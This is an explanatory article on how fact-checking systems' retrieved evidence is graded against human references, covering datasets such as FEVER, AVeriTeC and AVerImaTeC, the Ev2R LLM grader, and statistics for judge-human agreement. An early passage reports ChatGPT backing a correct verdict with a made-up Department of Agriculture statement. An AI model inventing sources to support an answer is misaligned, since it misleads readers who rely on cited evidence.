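# Model grading of retrieved evidence against human-annotated references, and its reliability when the evidence contains images

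## What is graded, and against what

Automated fact-checking uses software to do part of the work of a journalist who checks rumours. The software starts from a *claim*, a statement that someone has made in public. It searches for relevant material and returns a *verdict*, a label such as "supported" or "refuted". The statements and any images that the software submits in support of its verdict are the *retrieved evidence*.

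To measure such a system, researchers need claims that people have already checked. The evidence those people recorded for a claim is its *reference evidence*, and a system scores well when the evidence it retrieves matches the reference. In recent datasets, a language model makes this comparison. Where the evidence contains pictures, the comparison is made by a *multimodal model*, which takes images as well as text as input. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", and the model that does the scoring can be called simply the *grader*.

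### Why a correct verdict is not enough

A system can reach the right verdict without good evidence. It has only three or four labels to choose from, so it can often guess correctly, especially since real datasets are unbalanced. *AVERIMATEC* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of claims with images in which 78.1% of the test claims carry the label "refuted". A program that always answers "refuted", without searching for evidence, would get that share of the verdicts right.

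Invented evidence is a worse problem. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, gave ChatGPT the claim that a cup of dandelion greens supplies 535% of a person's daily vitamin K and 112% of their vitamin A. ChatGPT correctly returned "supported", so it would get full marks if only the verdict were graded. But it backed the verdict with a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist, and the vitamin A figure in that statement, 338%, did not match the claim.

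The usual remedy is to give credit for a verdict only when the evidence is right too. It goes back to *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification), which presents a dataset of 185,445 claims. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write the claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Their baseline system chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but the figure fell to 31.87% when they also required correct evidence.

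Requiring evidence changes how systems rank as well as how they score. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports on a competition in which 23 teams ran their systems on the same hidden test claims. The winning team's score fell only four points when evidence counted, from 68.21% to 64.21%. One unnamed team ranked seventh on label accuracy, with 57.32%, but 22nd of 24 entries when it also had to show evidence, with 22.89%.

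### From exact matching to word overlap

FEVER could score evidence without any judgment because its annotators recorded evidence as exact sentences from one closed source, the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. For instance, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA needs one sentence from the article on the riots and another from the article on Los Angeles County, and a short program can check whether a system returned both. Where annotators had recorded several alternative sets of sentences, a system needed to return only one complete set.

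Even here the reference was incomplete. Thorne and colleagues asked expert annotators, with no time limit, to search all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could be used as evidence for a 1% sample of the data. The regular annotators had recorded 72.36% of what the experts found. Coverage was worst for simple claims. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them from lists of his films. After the competition, volunteers reviewed evidence that systems had submitted for 618 claims and found 308 valid sets that were missing from the reference and that exact matching had counted as errors.

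Exact matching does not work on the open web, where the same fact can appear on a government page, in a newspaper and in a PDF, in different words each time. AVeriTeC, a dataset of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, allows evidence from any website, so there is no fixed list of sentences to check it against. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos therefore used METEOR, a machine translation metric that scores two texts by the words they share. They matched each reference question and answer with a retrieved one to maximise the total overlap, and recommended a cutoff of 0.25 for adequate evidence.

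Two people who check the same claim can collect different evidence, whereas two translations are supposed to render the same sentence. When a second group of annotators redid 100 of the claims, one recorded that South Africa ranked ninth of 53 African countries in alcohol consumption, and another recorded that South Africans drink 7.1 litres each on average. Either may be a fair way to compare South Africa with its neighbours, but they share almost no words. Over the 100 claims, the two groups of annotators scored 0.22 against each other, which is below the cutoff. The baseline system scored 0.21, nearly the same, even though its low scores came much more often from evidence that was plainly wrong.

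Word overlap can also give a high score to evidence that contradicts the reference, because changing a figure leaves almost every word in place. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the retrieved evidence gave different numbers from the reference but scored high because its wording was similar. The organisers also had people rate how much of the reference each of 278 pieces of evidence covered. The correlation between those ratings and METEOR, the word-overlap score, was 0.005 by one measure and −0.024 by another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Human ratings and METEOR still ranked the teams in much the same order, though the organisers call the sample small.

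### Three ways to grade

A language model can recognise a paraphrase and notice that a changed number matters, but it still needs to be told what to judge. *Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of grading by what the grader receives besides the retrieved evidence.

*Grading against a reference* compares the system's evidence with the evidence that human annotators recorded. The grader splits both into single facts and checks whether the other side supports each one. *Evidence recall* is the share of reference facts found in the retrieved evidence, and *evidence precision* is the share of retrieved facts that the reference supports. This method lets anyone see which fact was missing. Like exact matching, though to a lesser degree, it gives no credit for good evidence that the annotators did not record. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of a claim that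 Nigeria is the fifth-largest recipient of money sent home by emigrants. The reference ranks it seventh, and one system's evidence ranks it sixth. Both refute the claim, but the grader counts them as a mismatch. The grader is not clearly wrong, since Nigeria cannot have been both sixth and seventh in the same ranking.

*Grading through the verdict* does not use the reference evidence. A model reads the claim and the retrieved evidence, and the score is the probability it assigns to the annotators' verdict. The evidence on Nigeria should do well under this scheme, because it leads to "refuted". For the claim that Scotland spends more per head on health than the rest of the UK, the reference evidence puts Scotland's spending at £2,507 per person, less than Wales or Northern Ireland. A system found the same kind of comparison for 2013/14, when Scotland's £2,187 was the highest of the four countries.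 That evidence leads to "supported", so it gets a low score. The score is defensible, but it does not show that the system asked the right questions and found different figures. The scheme also cannot catch an invented source that points to the right verdict.

*Grading without a reference* needs no annotation. The grader splits the claim into facts and counts how many the retrieved evidence supports or contradicts. Akhtar and colleagues' prompt includes a worked example, a claim that Mukesh Ambani, the richest man in Asia, had cancer surgery at a New York hospital on a certain date. The claim breaks into four facts. The evidence bears on only one, the date, so the score would be one in four. Because support and contradiction count equally, evidence that wrongly supports every part of a claim would score as high as evidence that correctly refutes it.

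The Ev2R scorer averages the first kind of score with the verdict-based score. For their dataset of claims with images, Cao and colleagues grade the evidence only against the reference. They acknowledge that this scores a system too low when its evidence is reasonable but absent from the annotations.

### The AVerImaTeC dataset

AVerImaTeC applies the AVeriTeC scheme to *image-text claims*. Ullrich and Drchal (2026) explain in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* that the truth of such a claim depends on the written statement, what the images show, whether they are authentic and whether they appear in their right context. The dataset is somewhat narrower than this definition because Cao and colleagues left out claims with manipulated images. A typical claim in it pairs a real photograph with a false story.

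The work began with 2,353 fact-checking articles and went through up to five annotators per claim:

1. One annotator extracted the claim and its images, and added whatever context a stranger would need to understand it without the article.
2. Another turned the fact-checker's reasoning into questions and answers, with links to web sources, and chose a provisional verdict.
3. A third, who could not see the article, chose a verdict from the questions and answers alone and wrote a justification.
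4. If the two verdicts differed, which suggested that the evidence was too thin, a fourth annotator revised the questions and answers and a fifth judged them afresh.

About 15% of claims needed the extra round, and the team discarded those whose verdicts still disagreed. This left 1,297 claims, averaging 2.92 questions each. The team split them in date order into 793 for training, 152 for development and 352 for testing.

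Annotators could use only evidence from before the date of the claim. This excluded the fact-checking article, which would have revealed the answer, and put annotators in roughly the position of a fact-checker facing a new rumour. The dates are approximate because software estimated when web pages were published, and some claims had no exact date. For those claims, 5% of the total, Cao and colleagues used the date of the fact-checking article, which may have come out some days later.

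There are four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting/cherry-picking. The last includes claims that are true but misleading. Most claims are refuted (95.3% in the training set and 78.1% in the test set), mostly because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that look false.

One annotated claim shows what a grader has to work with. On 12 August 2020 a photograph circulated on Facebook with the text "Kamala Harris with her parents and she is not a black American." The annotators recorded five questions and answers, given here in shortened form:

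| | Question | Reference answer | Asks about the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | When did the photograph appear? | It dates from 2016. | Yes |
| 2 | Were Harris's parents alive in 2016? | Her mother died in 2009. | No |
| 3 | Who are the people in it? | Harris and two supporters, Suneil and Rohini Parulekar, at the 2016 Pratham gala. | Yes |
| 4 | What is Harris's ethnic background? | Her parents are Jamaican and Indian. | No |
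| 5 | Can someone with a Jamaican or an Indian parent be a black American? | Yes; not all black people are African American. | No |

The verdict is "refuted" because the photograph is out of context and the text is false. The five reference answers are very uneven as search targets. The first two prove something about the photograph only when combined. The third is enough to settle the question about the parents, but a system that found only that answer would have recovered one of the five. The fifth is more like a step in an argument than something found on a website, and a system could easily reach the right verdict without writing it down.

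Before grading, a language model rewrites each question and answer as an *evidence statement*, a single sentence that makes sense by itself. An *image token* such as [IMG_1] stands for any picture. The first pair above becomes "[IMG_1] was published in 2016." The recorded answer gives 2016 as the year the photograph was taken, so the rewriting slightly changes the meaning. In the 2026 competition on this dataset, described in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), teams submit evidence statements directly, with a web address for each one and the images separate from the text. They also submit a verdict and a written justification.

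Images are the subject of 62.5% of the questions, but only 1.6% of the answers are images. In the test set, that works out to about 16 image answers for some 1,100 questions. Annotators who asked about an image had to choose it from the claim or from an earlier answer, and because so few answers were images, they nearly always chose the claim's own. They searched with that image and almost always found text, such as a date, a name or the occasion. A grader that compares images is therefore mostly checking whether a system attached the claim's own image to the right statement, and only rarely whether it found a new one. Most claims have only one image, but in the 23.7% that have several, a system can also attach the wrong one.

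## How agreement between a grader and people is measured

To measure how well a grader can replace human raters, researchers ask people to rate a sample of the evidence it has graded and compare the two sets of ratings. The result depends a good deal on the statistic they choose. Some statistics suit labels, such as "found" and "not found", and others suit scores on a scale.

### Agreement on labels

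*Percentage agreement* is the share of items to which the grader and a person give the same label. It does not show whether the grader accepts too many answers or too few. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which presents a test of legal question answering, reports 88.3% agreement between a model grader and human raters. In 10.8% of cases the grader rejected an answer that people accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted an answer that people rejected. As a result, the grader marked 62.1% of the answers correct, while people marked 72.0% correct.

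Percentage agreement also includes matches that guessing would produce. *Cohen's kappa* removes them:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random, each at their own usual rates. Suppose a person and a grader each mark 90 of 100 statements "found" and agree on 84. Chance would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement, so κ is only 0.11. If each had marked 50 statements "found", chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% would give a κ of 0.68. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It can fall below 0, but the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* advises that only values between 0 and 1 have a useful meaning.

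*Fleiss' kappa* uses the same formula but works for any number of raters. Its pₒ is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over items. Its pₑ comes from pooling all the raters' labels, squaring each label's share and adding the squares. Suppose a person marks 60 of 100 statements "found", the grader marks 40, and they agree on 80. Half of the pooled labels are "found", so chance agreement is 50% and Fleiss' kappa is 0.60. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own rate, so chance agreement is 48% and κ is 0.62.

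*Randolph's kappa* sets pₑ to 1/k, where k is the number of available labels, regardless of how often raters use each one. With two labels, the raters who each marked 90 statements "found" would score 0.68 instead of 0.11.

Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on almost every item, if one label is much more common than the others. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, but their Fleiss' kappa was 0.14 because nearly all the labels had the same value.

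A gap between percentage agreement and kappa can have other causes too. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges of which of two chatbot answers is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, with a κ of 0.51. The percentage leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so guessing doesn't explain the whole gap.

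### One set of verdicts, two kappas

AVerImaTeC's annotations show how much the choice of kappa matters. Cao and colleagues had a different group of annotators re-annotate 100 claims and compared the verdicts. Randolph's kappa was 0.742 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.450. On a widely used scale, the first value would count as "substantial" agreement and the second as "moderate".

Both values follow from the same raw agreement of about 81%. With four possible verdicts, Randolph's chance agreement is 25%, and (0.81 − 0.25) / 0.75 is about 0.74. For Fleiss' kappa to be 0.450, chance agreement must be about 65%, since (0.81 − 0.65) / 0.35 is about 0.45. That 65% is plausible when most claims are "refuted", and the label shares in the test set alone would give 63%.

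Across the whole dataset, about 90% of claims are refuted, so chance agreement would be about 82%. The 100 claims therefore seem to have had a more even mix of verdicts than the full dataset. If the annotators had reached the same 81% agreement on a typical sample, Fleiss' kappa would have been slightly below zero.

Cao and colleagues prefer Randolph's kappa because it was designed for unbalanced data. It doesn't lower the score when most claims really do share a label, but it also raises the score of annotators who answer "refuted" out of habit. Suppose two people never read the claims, and each answers "refuted" at random 80% of the time and splits the other answers evenly among the remaining three labels. They would agree on about 65% of claims, which gives a Randolph's kappa of 0.54 and a Fleiss' kappa of zero. The Fleiss' kappa of 0.450 is therefore the better measure of whether annotators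 can tell the claims apart. *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement* warns that such coefficients can lead to different conclusions, and recommends first testing whether the raters use the labels at the same rates.

### Agreement on scores

When ratings are scores, a near miss should cost less than a wide one. *Krippendorff's alpha* allows for this by comparing amounts of disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

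For numerical scores, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole pool. Other versions of alpha handle labels and ranks. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings, as He, Leng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*

*Pearson's r* measures how closely two sets of scores, x and y, follow a straight line:

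r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

*Spearman's ρ* is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and dᵢ is the difference between an item's two ranks. *Kendall's τ* is (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2), where C is the number of item pairs that both raters put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders.

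*Bland–Altman analysis* uses the differences between the grader's scores and people's. The mean difference is the *bias*. The *limits of agreement* are the bias plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them should fall between these limits.

Suppose people give five pieces of evidence the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale. Three invented graders score the same evidence:

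| Grader | Scores | Exact matches | r | ρ | τ | α | Bias (limits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always two points too generous | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | +2 (2 to 2) |
| Swaps two items | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 60% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0 (−1.4 to 1.4) |
| One wild score | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 80% | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | +1 (−3.4 to 5.4) |

The generous grader never gives the right score, yet all three of its correlations are perfect. Pearson's formula subtracts each rater's own average, so a constant error disappears. That error is harmless if the scores are only used to rank systems, but it matters when a system must exceed a fixed evidence score before its verdict can count, because two extra points can let bad evidence pass. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark on German law, therefore reports Cohen's kappa at the pass mark and the average size of the errors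 alongside correlations.

Rank correlations also miss the wild score, because 10 is still the highest of the five. Ties are another problem. If people rate 100 items from 1 to 5, many items must share a score, and Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond correlation* that researchers disagree about how well rank correlations handle this. A variant called τ-b adjusts for ties. Bias can also mislead, because a grader that is generous to poor evidence and harsh on good evidence can have a bias of zero. Plotting the difference between the two scores for each item against their average reveals this pattern.

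### Single items and whole systems

A grader can be unreliable on individual claims and still rank systems correctly. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives formulas for both kinds of agreement. *Item-level* agreement is the correlation between the grader's scores and people's scores across systems, calculated for each claim and then averaged over all claims. *System-level* agreement is the correlation across systems between the grader's average scores and people's average scores, with each system's scores averaged over all claims.

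Suppose people give systems A, B and C the scores 1, 2 and 3 on each of three claims. The grader gives them 1, 3 and 2 on the first claim; 2, 1 and 3 on the second; and 1, 2 and 3 on the third. The correlations on the three claims are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so item-level agreement, their average, is 0.67. But the grader's average scores for the systems are 1.33, 2 and 2.67, which correlate perfectly with people's averages, so system-level agreement is 1.

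A grader's errors on individual items can cancel out in the average if they don't favour any system. This may be why word overlap ranked the teams in the AVeriTeC shared task much as people did, even though its scores for single pieces of evidence had almost no correlation with human scores. Agreement on the ranking of systems is enough for a leaderboard, but a developer who wants to know which evidence failed needs a grader that agrees with people on individual items.

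System-level agreement also depends on how different the systems are. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes how the correlation between ROUGE-1, a word-overlap metric, and human judgments falls to near zero when the systems have very similar scores. A grader that correlates highly with human judgments across strong and weak systems may therefore be unable to separate the top two.

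### Disagreement among people

People's ratings contain noise, and this limits how well any grader can correlate with them. The *attenuation formula*, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, gives the size of the effect:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of people × reliability of grader)

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in ratings that is not random noise. The correlation between two comparable raters estimates it. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.49, a grader with no errors would correlate with either person's ratings at √0.49 = 0.70. If a perfectly repeatable grader reached 0.42, its correlation after correcting for noise in the person's ratings would be 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. Averaging the two people's ratings would raise their reliability to 2 × 0.49 / (1 + 0.49) = 0.66, and the error-free grader's correlation with them to √0.66 = 0.81.

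The ceiling of 0.70 is higher than the 0.49 between the two people because a perfect grader adds no noise. Noise in the human ratings therefore cannot fully explain why a grader agrees with people less than they agree with each other, as happened in the 2026 AVerImaTeC shared task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. The ceiling there is about 0.98, so noise in the annotators' ratings can explain very little of a grader's lower correlation with them.

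The formula assumes that errors are random and independent, so people who share a misunderstanding will look reliable, and so will a grader that makes the same mistake on every run. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 even though it had the strongest preference of the 21 models for answers in one position.

Noisy human labels can also make a grader look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues used MNLI, a dataset in which five people label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Across all items, Krippendorff's alpha between a Claude model and the human majority was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among the people. But on the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the model's alpha was only 0.83, compared with 1 among the people.

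Some of that contrast comes from how the comparison is set up. People's agreement on unanimous items is 1 by definition, so the model could only tie or do worse. The majority of five labels is also less noisy than any one person's label, which helps the model in the overall comparison. The model's disagreement with 11% of the unanimous labels is more informative, because noise in the human labels is unlikely to explain it. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for items on which people were certain and uncertain.

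### Sample size and the spread of scores

A correlation from a small sample is a rough estimate. The usual confidence interval for r relies on *Fisher's transformation*, which converts r to a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

The 95% interval is z plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, converted back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1). For r = 0.40, it runs from 0.22 to 0.55 with 100 items and from 0.01 to 0.69 with 25. System-level correlations use even fewer data points because n is the number of systems. With ten systems, an r of 0.80 has an interval from 0.34 to 0.95.

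The formula assumes independent items. If several systems answered the same claims, their ratings are not independent. A better method in that case is a *bootstrap* that resamples whole claims many times to see how much r varies.

The choice of items also affects r. Suppose a grader's score is the human score plus random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the human scores have a standard deviation of s, then r = s / √(s² + 1). Scores spread evenly from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of 1.41, which gives an r of 0.82. If most of the evidence is poor and the standard deviation is only 0.5, r drops to 0.45, even though the grader's errors are the same size.

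Picking equal numbers of items at each score therefore usually gives a higher correlation than a random sample would. This is a sensible way to check a grader across the whole scale, but the resulting r does not measure its agreement on typical output. A narrow range of scores has the opposite effect. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), models judged whether two database entries describe the same thing. Their Spearman correlations with people were 0.86 to 0.92 overall, but only 0.23 to 0.41 among true matches, which people had all scored high. That narrow range alone lowers the correlation, so these figures do not prove that the models were worse at judging matches.

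### When a model may replace annotators

None of these statistics comes with a natural pass mark. Several recent tests try to supply one by comparing the model with individual people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, measure how closely the model's rating matches those of the remaining annotators, and do the same for the annotator set aside.
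2. Find the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
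4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For example, suppose a model does at least as well as a crowd worker on 80% of items, and the worker does at least as well as the model on 85%. The model's 0.80 exceeds 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75, so the model wins if there are enough items to rule out chance.

One of the ten datasets consisted of ratings of skin lesions in photographs. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with people's, and it won against all six annotators. GPT-4o's had a correlation of 0.67, and it won against none. Models passed the test on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical.

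The "Statistical Turing Test" of He and colleagues instead replaces each annotator in turn with the model, recalculates Krippendorff's alpha on 300 bootstrap samples, and tests whether alpha rises or falls by less than a set margin. The model they tested passed on film ratings but failed on statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Failing means only that the test did not establish equivalence, not that the model is worse. A model can also fail by raising agreement too much.

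Both procedures need the same annotators to rate every item, which large projects seldom manage. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human ratings for each, and replaces one at random with the model's. The model passes if the test rules out, at the 5% level, that the swap increases disagreement (1 − α) by 10% or more. A model that rates at random can pass when people barely agree, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2.

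Under the standard prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. No model passed on Flickr8k-Expert, in which experts rate how well a caption fits a photograph. Human alpha there was 0.87, so the permitted loss was only 0.1 × (1 − 0.87) = 0.013, and even the best model lowered alpha to 0.85. On a set of small photographs with known correct labels, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test identifies capable models, at least for simple labels.

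Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, test a task closer to evidence grading, in which the model compares a written answer with a reference answer. Three people scored 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. A model must first reach an r of at least 0.80 with their average score, which 36 of 54 models did. Han and colleagues then average the model's Cohen's kappa with each person and calculate how far it lies from the average kappa between people:

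z = (κ of model − mean κ between people) / standard deviation of κ between people

A model is called "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. Of the 36 models, 23 were human-like and 4 super-consistent. Super-consistent models may be more reliable than any one person, or they may ignore subtleties that people reasonably disagree about.

The z-scores may be unreliable because three people form only three pairs, too few for a dependable standard deviation. The published values are also inconsistent with the stated human average of 0.801. A model with a κ of 0.780 has a z-score of almost zero, and a model with a κ of 0.804 has a higher z-score than one with a κ of 0.806.

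Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Cao and colleagues use as their grader, counted as human-like, with an r of 0.843 and a κ of 0.769. That result covers only written answers, and a model's success on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on another. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 models at matching human preferences between chatbot answers, but 20th at picking the objectively correct answer.

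## Matching written evidence to the reference

In 2025 the AVeriTeC shared task switched from grading evidence by word overlap to Ev2R, which uses a language model. Ev2R compares the evidence with the reference fact by fact and also computes a score based on the verdict. The AVerImaTeC grader extends this method to images.

### Comparing facts

For the first component, a prompt asks a language model to do four things:

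1. Split the retrieved evidence and the reference evidence into *atomic facts*, each a separate sentence.
2. Check whether the reference evidence directly supports each retrieved fact.
3. Check whether the retrieved evidence directly supports each reference fact.
4. Report how many facts each side contains and how many of them have support.

Akhtar and colleagues adapted this from FActScore, a 2023 method that splits a model's output into facts and checks them against a knowledge source. Their prompt forbids outside knowledge, so a true statement earns nothing unless the other side supports it. The counts give precision, the share of retrieved facts with support, and recall, the share of reference facts with support. *F1* combines the two:

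F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is an average that stays low if either precision or recall is low.

One claim in AVeriTeC, from November 2020, is that the USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. The annotators chose the verdict "conflicting/cherry-picking", because emissions had fallen and then risen again. Their evidence contains four facts. Suppose a system returns the five invented facts in the lower half of this table:

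| Side | Fact | Supported by the other side? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Emissions were 7,371 million tonnes in 2007. | No |
| Reference | Emissions were 6,472.3 million tonnes in 2017. | Yes |
| Reference | After three years of decline, emissions rose sharply in 2018. | Yes |
| Reference | The estimated rise in 2018 was 3.4%. | Yes |
| Retrieved | Emissions were 6,472.3 million tonnes in 2017. | Yes |
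| Retrieved | Emissions rose sharply in 2018 after falling for three years. | Yes |
| Retrieved | The rise in 2018 was about 3.4%. | Yes |
| Retrieved | Power stations had replaced much of their coal with gas. | No |
| Retrieved | China emits more than the USA. | No |

Precision is 3/5 = 0.60, recall is 3/4 = 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. The fact about coal would help a reader understand the decline, but it lowers precision as much as the irrelevant fact about China.

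The scores also depend on where the model divides the text. With the same retrieved evidence, recall would be 2/3 = 0.67 if the model merged the last two reference facts, and 4/5 = 0.80 if it split the third into a decline and a rise. The facts are also not always atomic. In an example from Akhtar and colleagues, one "fact" is that onions may have some health benefits but that no evidence shows they cure colds, flu or bronchitis. The model has to give a single yes or no to the whole sentence, even if the evidence it is checked against covers only half of it.

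### Adding the verdict

The second component uses DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Akhtar and colleagues trained to choose a verdict. They started from a version that could already judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained it further on four fact-checking datasets, including FEVER and AVeriTeC. DeBERTa receives the claim and the retrieved evidence, but not the reference evidence. It gives each possible verdict a raw score, z, and a standard formula called *softmax* turns these into probabilities:

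confidence in the correct verdict = e^(z of the correct verdict) / sum of e^z over all verdicts

In the emissions example, suppose DeBERTa gives "conflicting/cherry-picking" a raw score of 3, "refuted" a 1 and the other two verdicts 0. The confidence is then 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7 + 1 + 1) = 0.81. The final score gives each component half the weight:

Ev2R = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × confidence in the correct verdict

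This comes to 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.74. Akhtar and colleagues chose equal weights to balance the components and report no comparison with other weights.

### Agreement with human ratings

To test Ev2R, Akhtar and colleagues used the 278 human ratings from the 2024 shared task. The raters came from 13 of the competing teams. Each team rated 30 pieces of evidence, five of which the organisers had already labelled as a check on quality. Raters scored five qualities from 1 to 5: *coverage* (how much of the reference the evidence captures), relevance to the claim, coherence, repetition and consistency. Coverage and relevance matter most here. Raters also chose the verdict the evidence supported, which shows whether it leads to the same verdict as the reference.

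Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded the evidence, about 12%, that raters found empty, incomprehensible or completely irrelevant. A grader would probably have given most of that evidence a low score too, so leaving it out may lower the correlations.

The table gives Spearman's ρ between each grader's scores and the human ratings:

| Grader | Coverage | Relevance | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
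| Hungarian METEOR (used in 2024) | 0.005 | 0.008 | −0.029 |
| Ordinary METEOR | 0.229 | 0.062 | 0.152 |
| GPT-4o without a reference | 0.237 | 0.292 | 0.240 |
| GPT-4o, precision only | 0.277 | 0.316 | 0.278 |
| GPT-4o, recall only | 0.339 | 0.277 | 0.314 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, recall only | 0.299 | 0.175 | 0.128 |
| DeBERTa only | 0.338 | 0.298 | 0.487 |
| Ev2R with GPT-4o | 0.321 | 0.297 | 0.500 |
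| Ev2R with Llama 3.1 70B | 0.328 | 0.224 | 0.324 |

*Hungarian METEOR* takes its name from the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing of reference and retrieved answers with the highest total:

score = highest possible sum of METEOR scores over the pairs / number of reference pairs

An unmatched reference pair counts as zero, which penalises systems that return too little. But repetition can raise the score. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues added two copies of every question to the baseline system's output, its evidence score rose by 2 points. One long retrieved answer may be the best match for several reference answers, and copies let it match them all.

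The pairing is a more likely cause of the near-zero correlations than word counting alone, because ordinary METEOR counts words in much the same way and reaches 0.229 on coverage. If a system splits the content of one reference answer across two of its own answers, only one of those two can count.

With 278 ratings, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.339 is about 0.23 to 0.44. The language-model graders are therefore clearly better than Hungarian METEOR on coverage, but too close to one another to rank. Their agreement with human ratings is also far from perfect.

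Disagreement among the human raters may explain part of the gap. Akhtar and colleagues report agreement on coverage only as a standard deviation of 1.119, and the standard deviation of all the coverage ratings together is about 1.32. If 1.119 is the typical spread among people who rated the same evidence, the reliability of a single rating is 1 − (1.119 / 1.32)² = 0.28, and even a perfect grader would correlate with it at about √0.28 = 0.53. Raters agreed much more on the verdict, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.727.

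DeBERTa does as well as GPT-4o's recall on coverage, which is odd because coverage is measured against the reference, and DeBERTa never receives the reference. Evidence that leads clearly to the right verdict probably tends to contain what the annotators found. Raters may also have given higher coverage scores to evidence that convinced them.

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that the choice of language model has only a limited effect on Ev2R. This holds for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which reach 0.500 and 0.472 on the verdict, but not for Llama 3.1 70B (0.324) or Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.129). The Flash result may not be sound. For one of Flash's correlations, −0.081, the paper lists a p-value of 0.803, which would fit a sample of about 12 items rather than 278.

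### Changing the evidence on purpose

A *perturbation test* changes the evidence in a known way to see whether the score moves when it should. Akhtar and colleagues ran such tests on the AVeriTeC test set with GPT-4o as the grader. The table shows how much each score changed:

| Change to the evidence | Should the score fall? | Precision | Recall | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a substantial part | Yes | −21.2% | −59.5% | −30.6% |
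| Shuffle all the words | Yes | −6.8% | −6.0% | −32.3% |
| Replace words with synonyms | No | −11.6% | −11.3% | −8.2% |
| Add typos or drop minor words | No | −4.3% | −3.9% | −11.5% |
| Write numerals as words | No | +0.1% | 0% | −8.3% |
| Repeat sentences | No | 0% | −0.1% | −26.2% |
| Insert a sentence from another claim | No | −28.7% | −2.2% | −31.8% |

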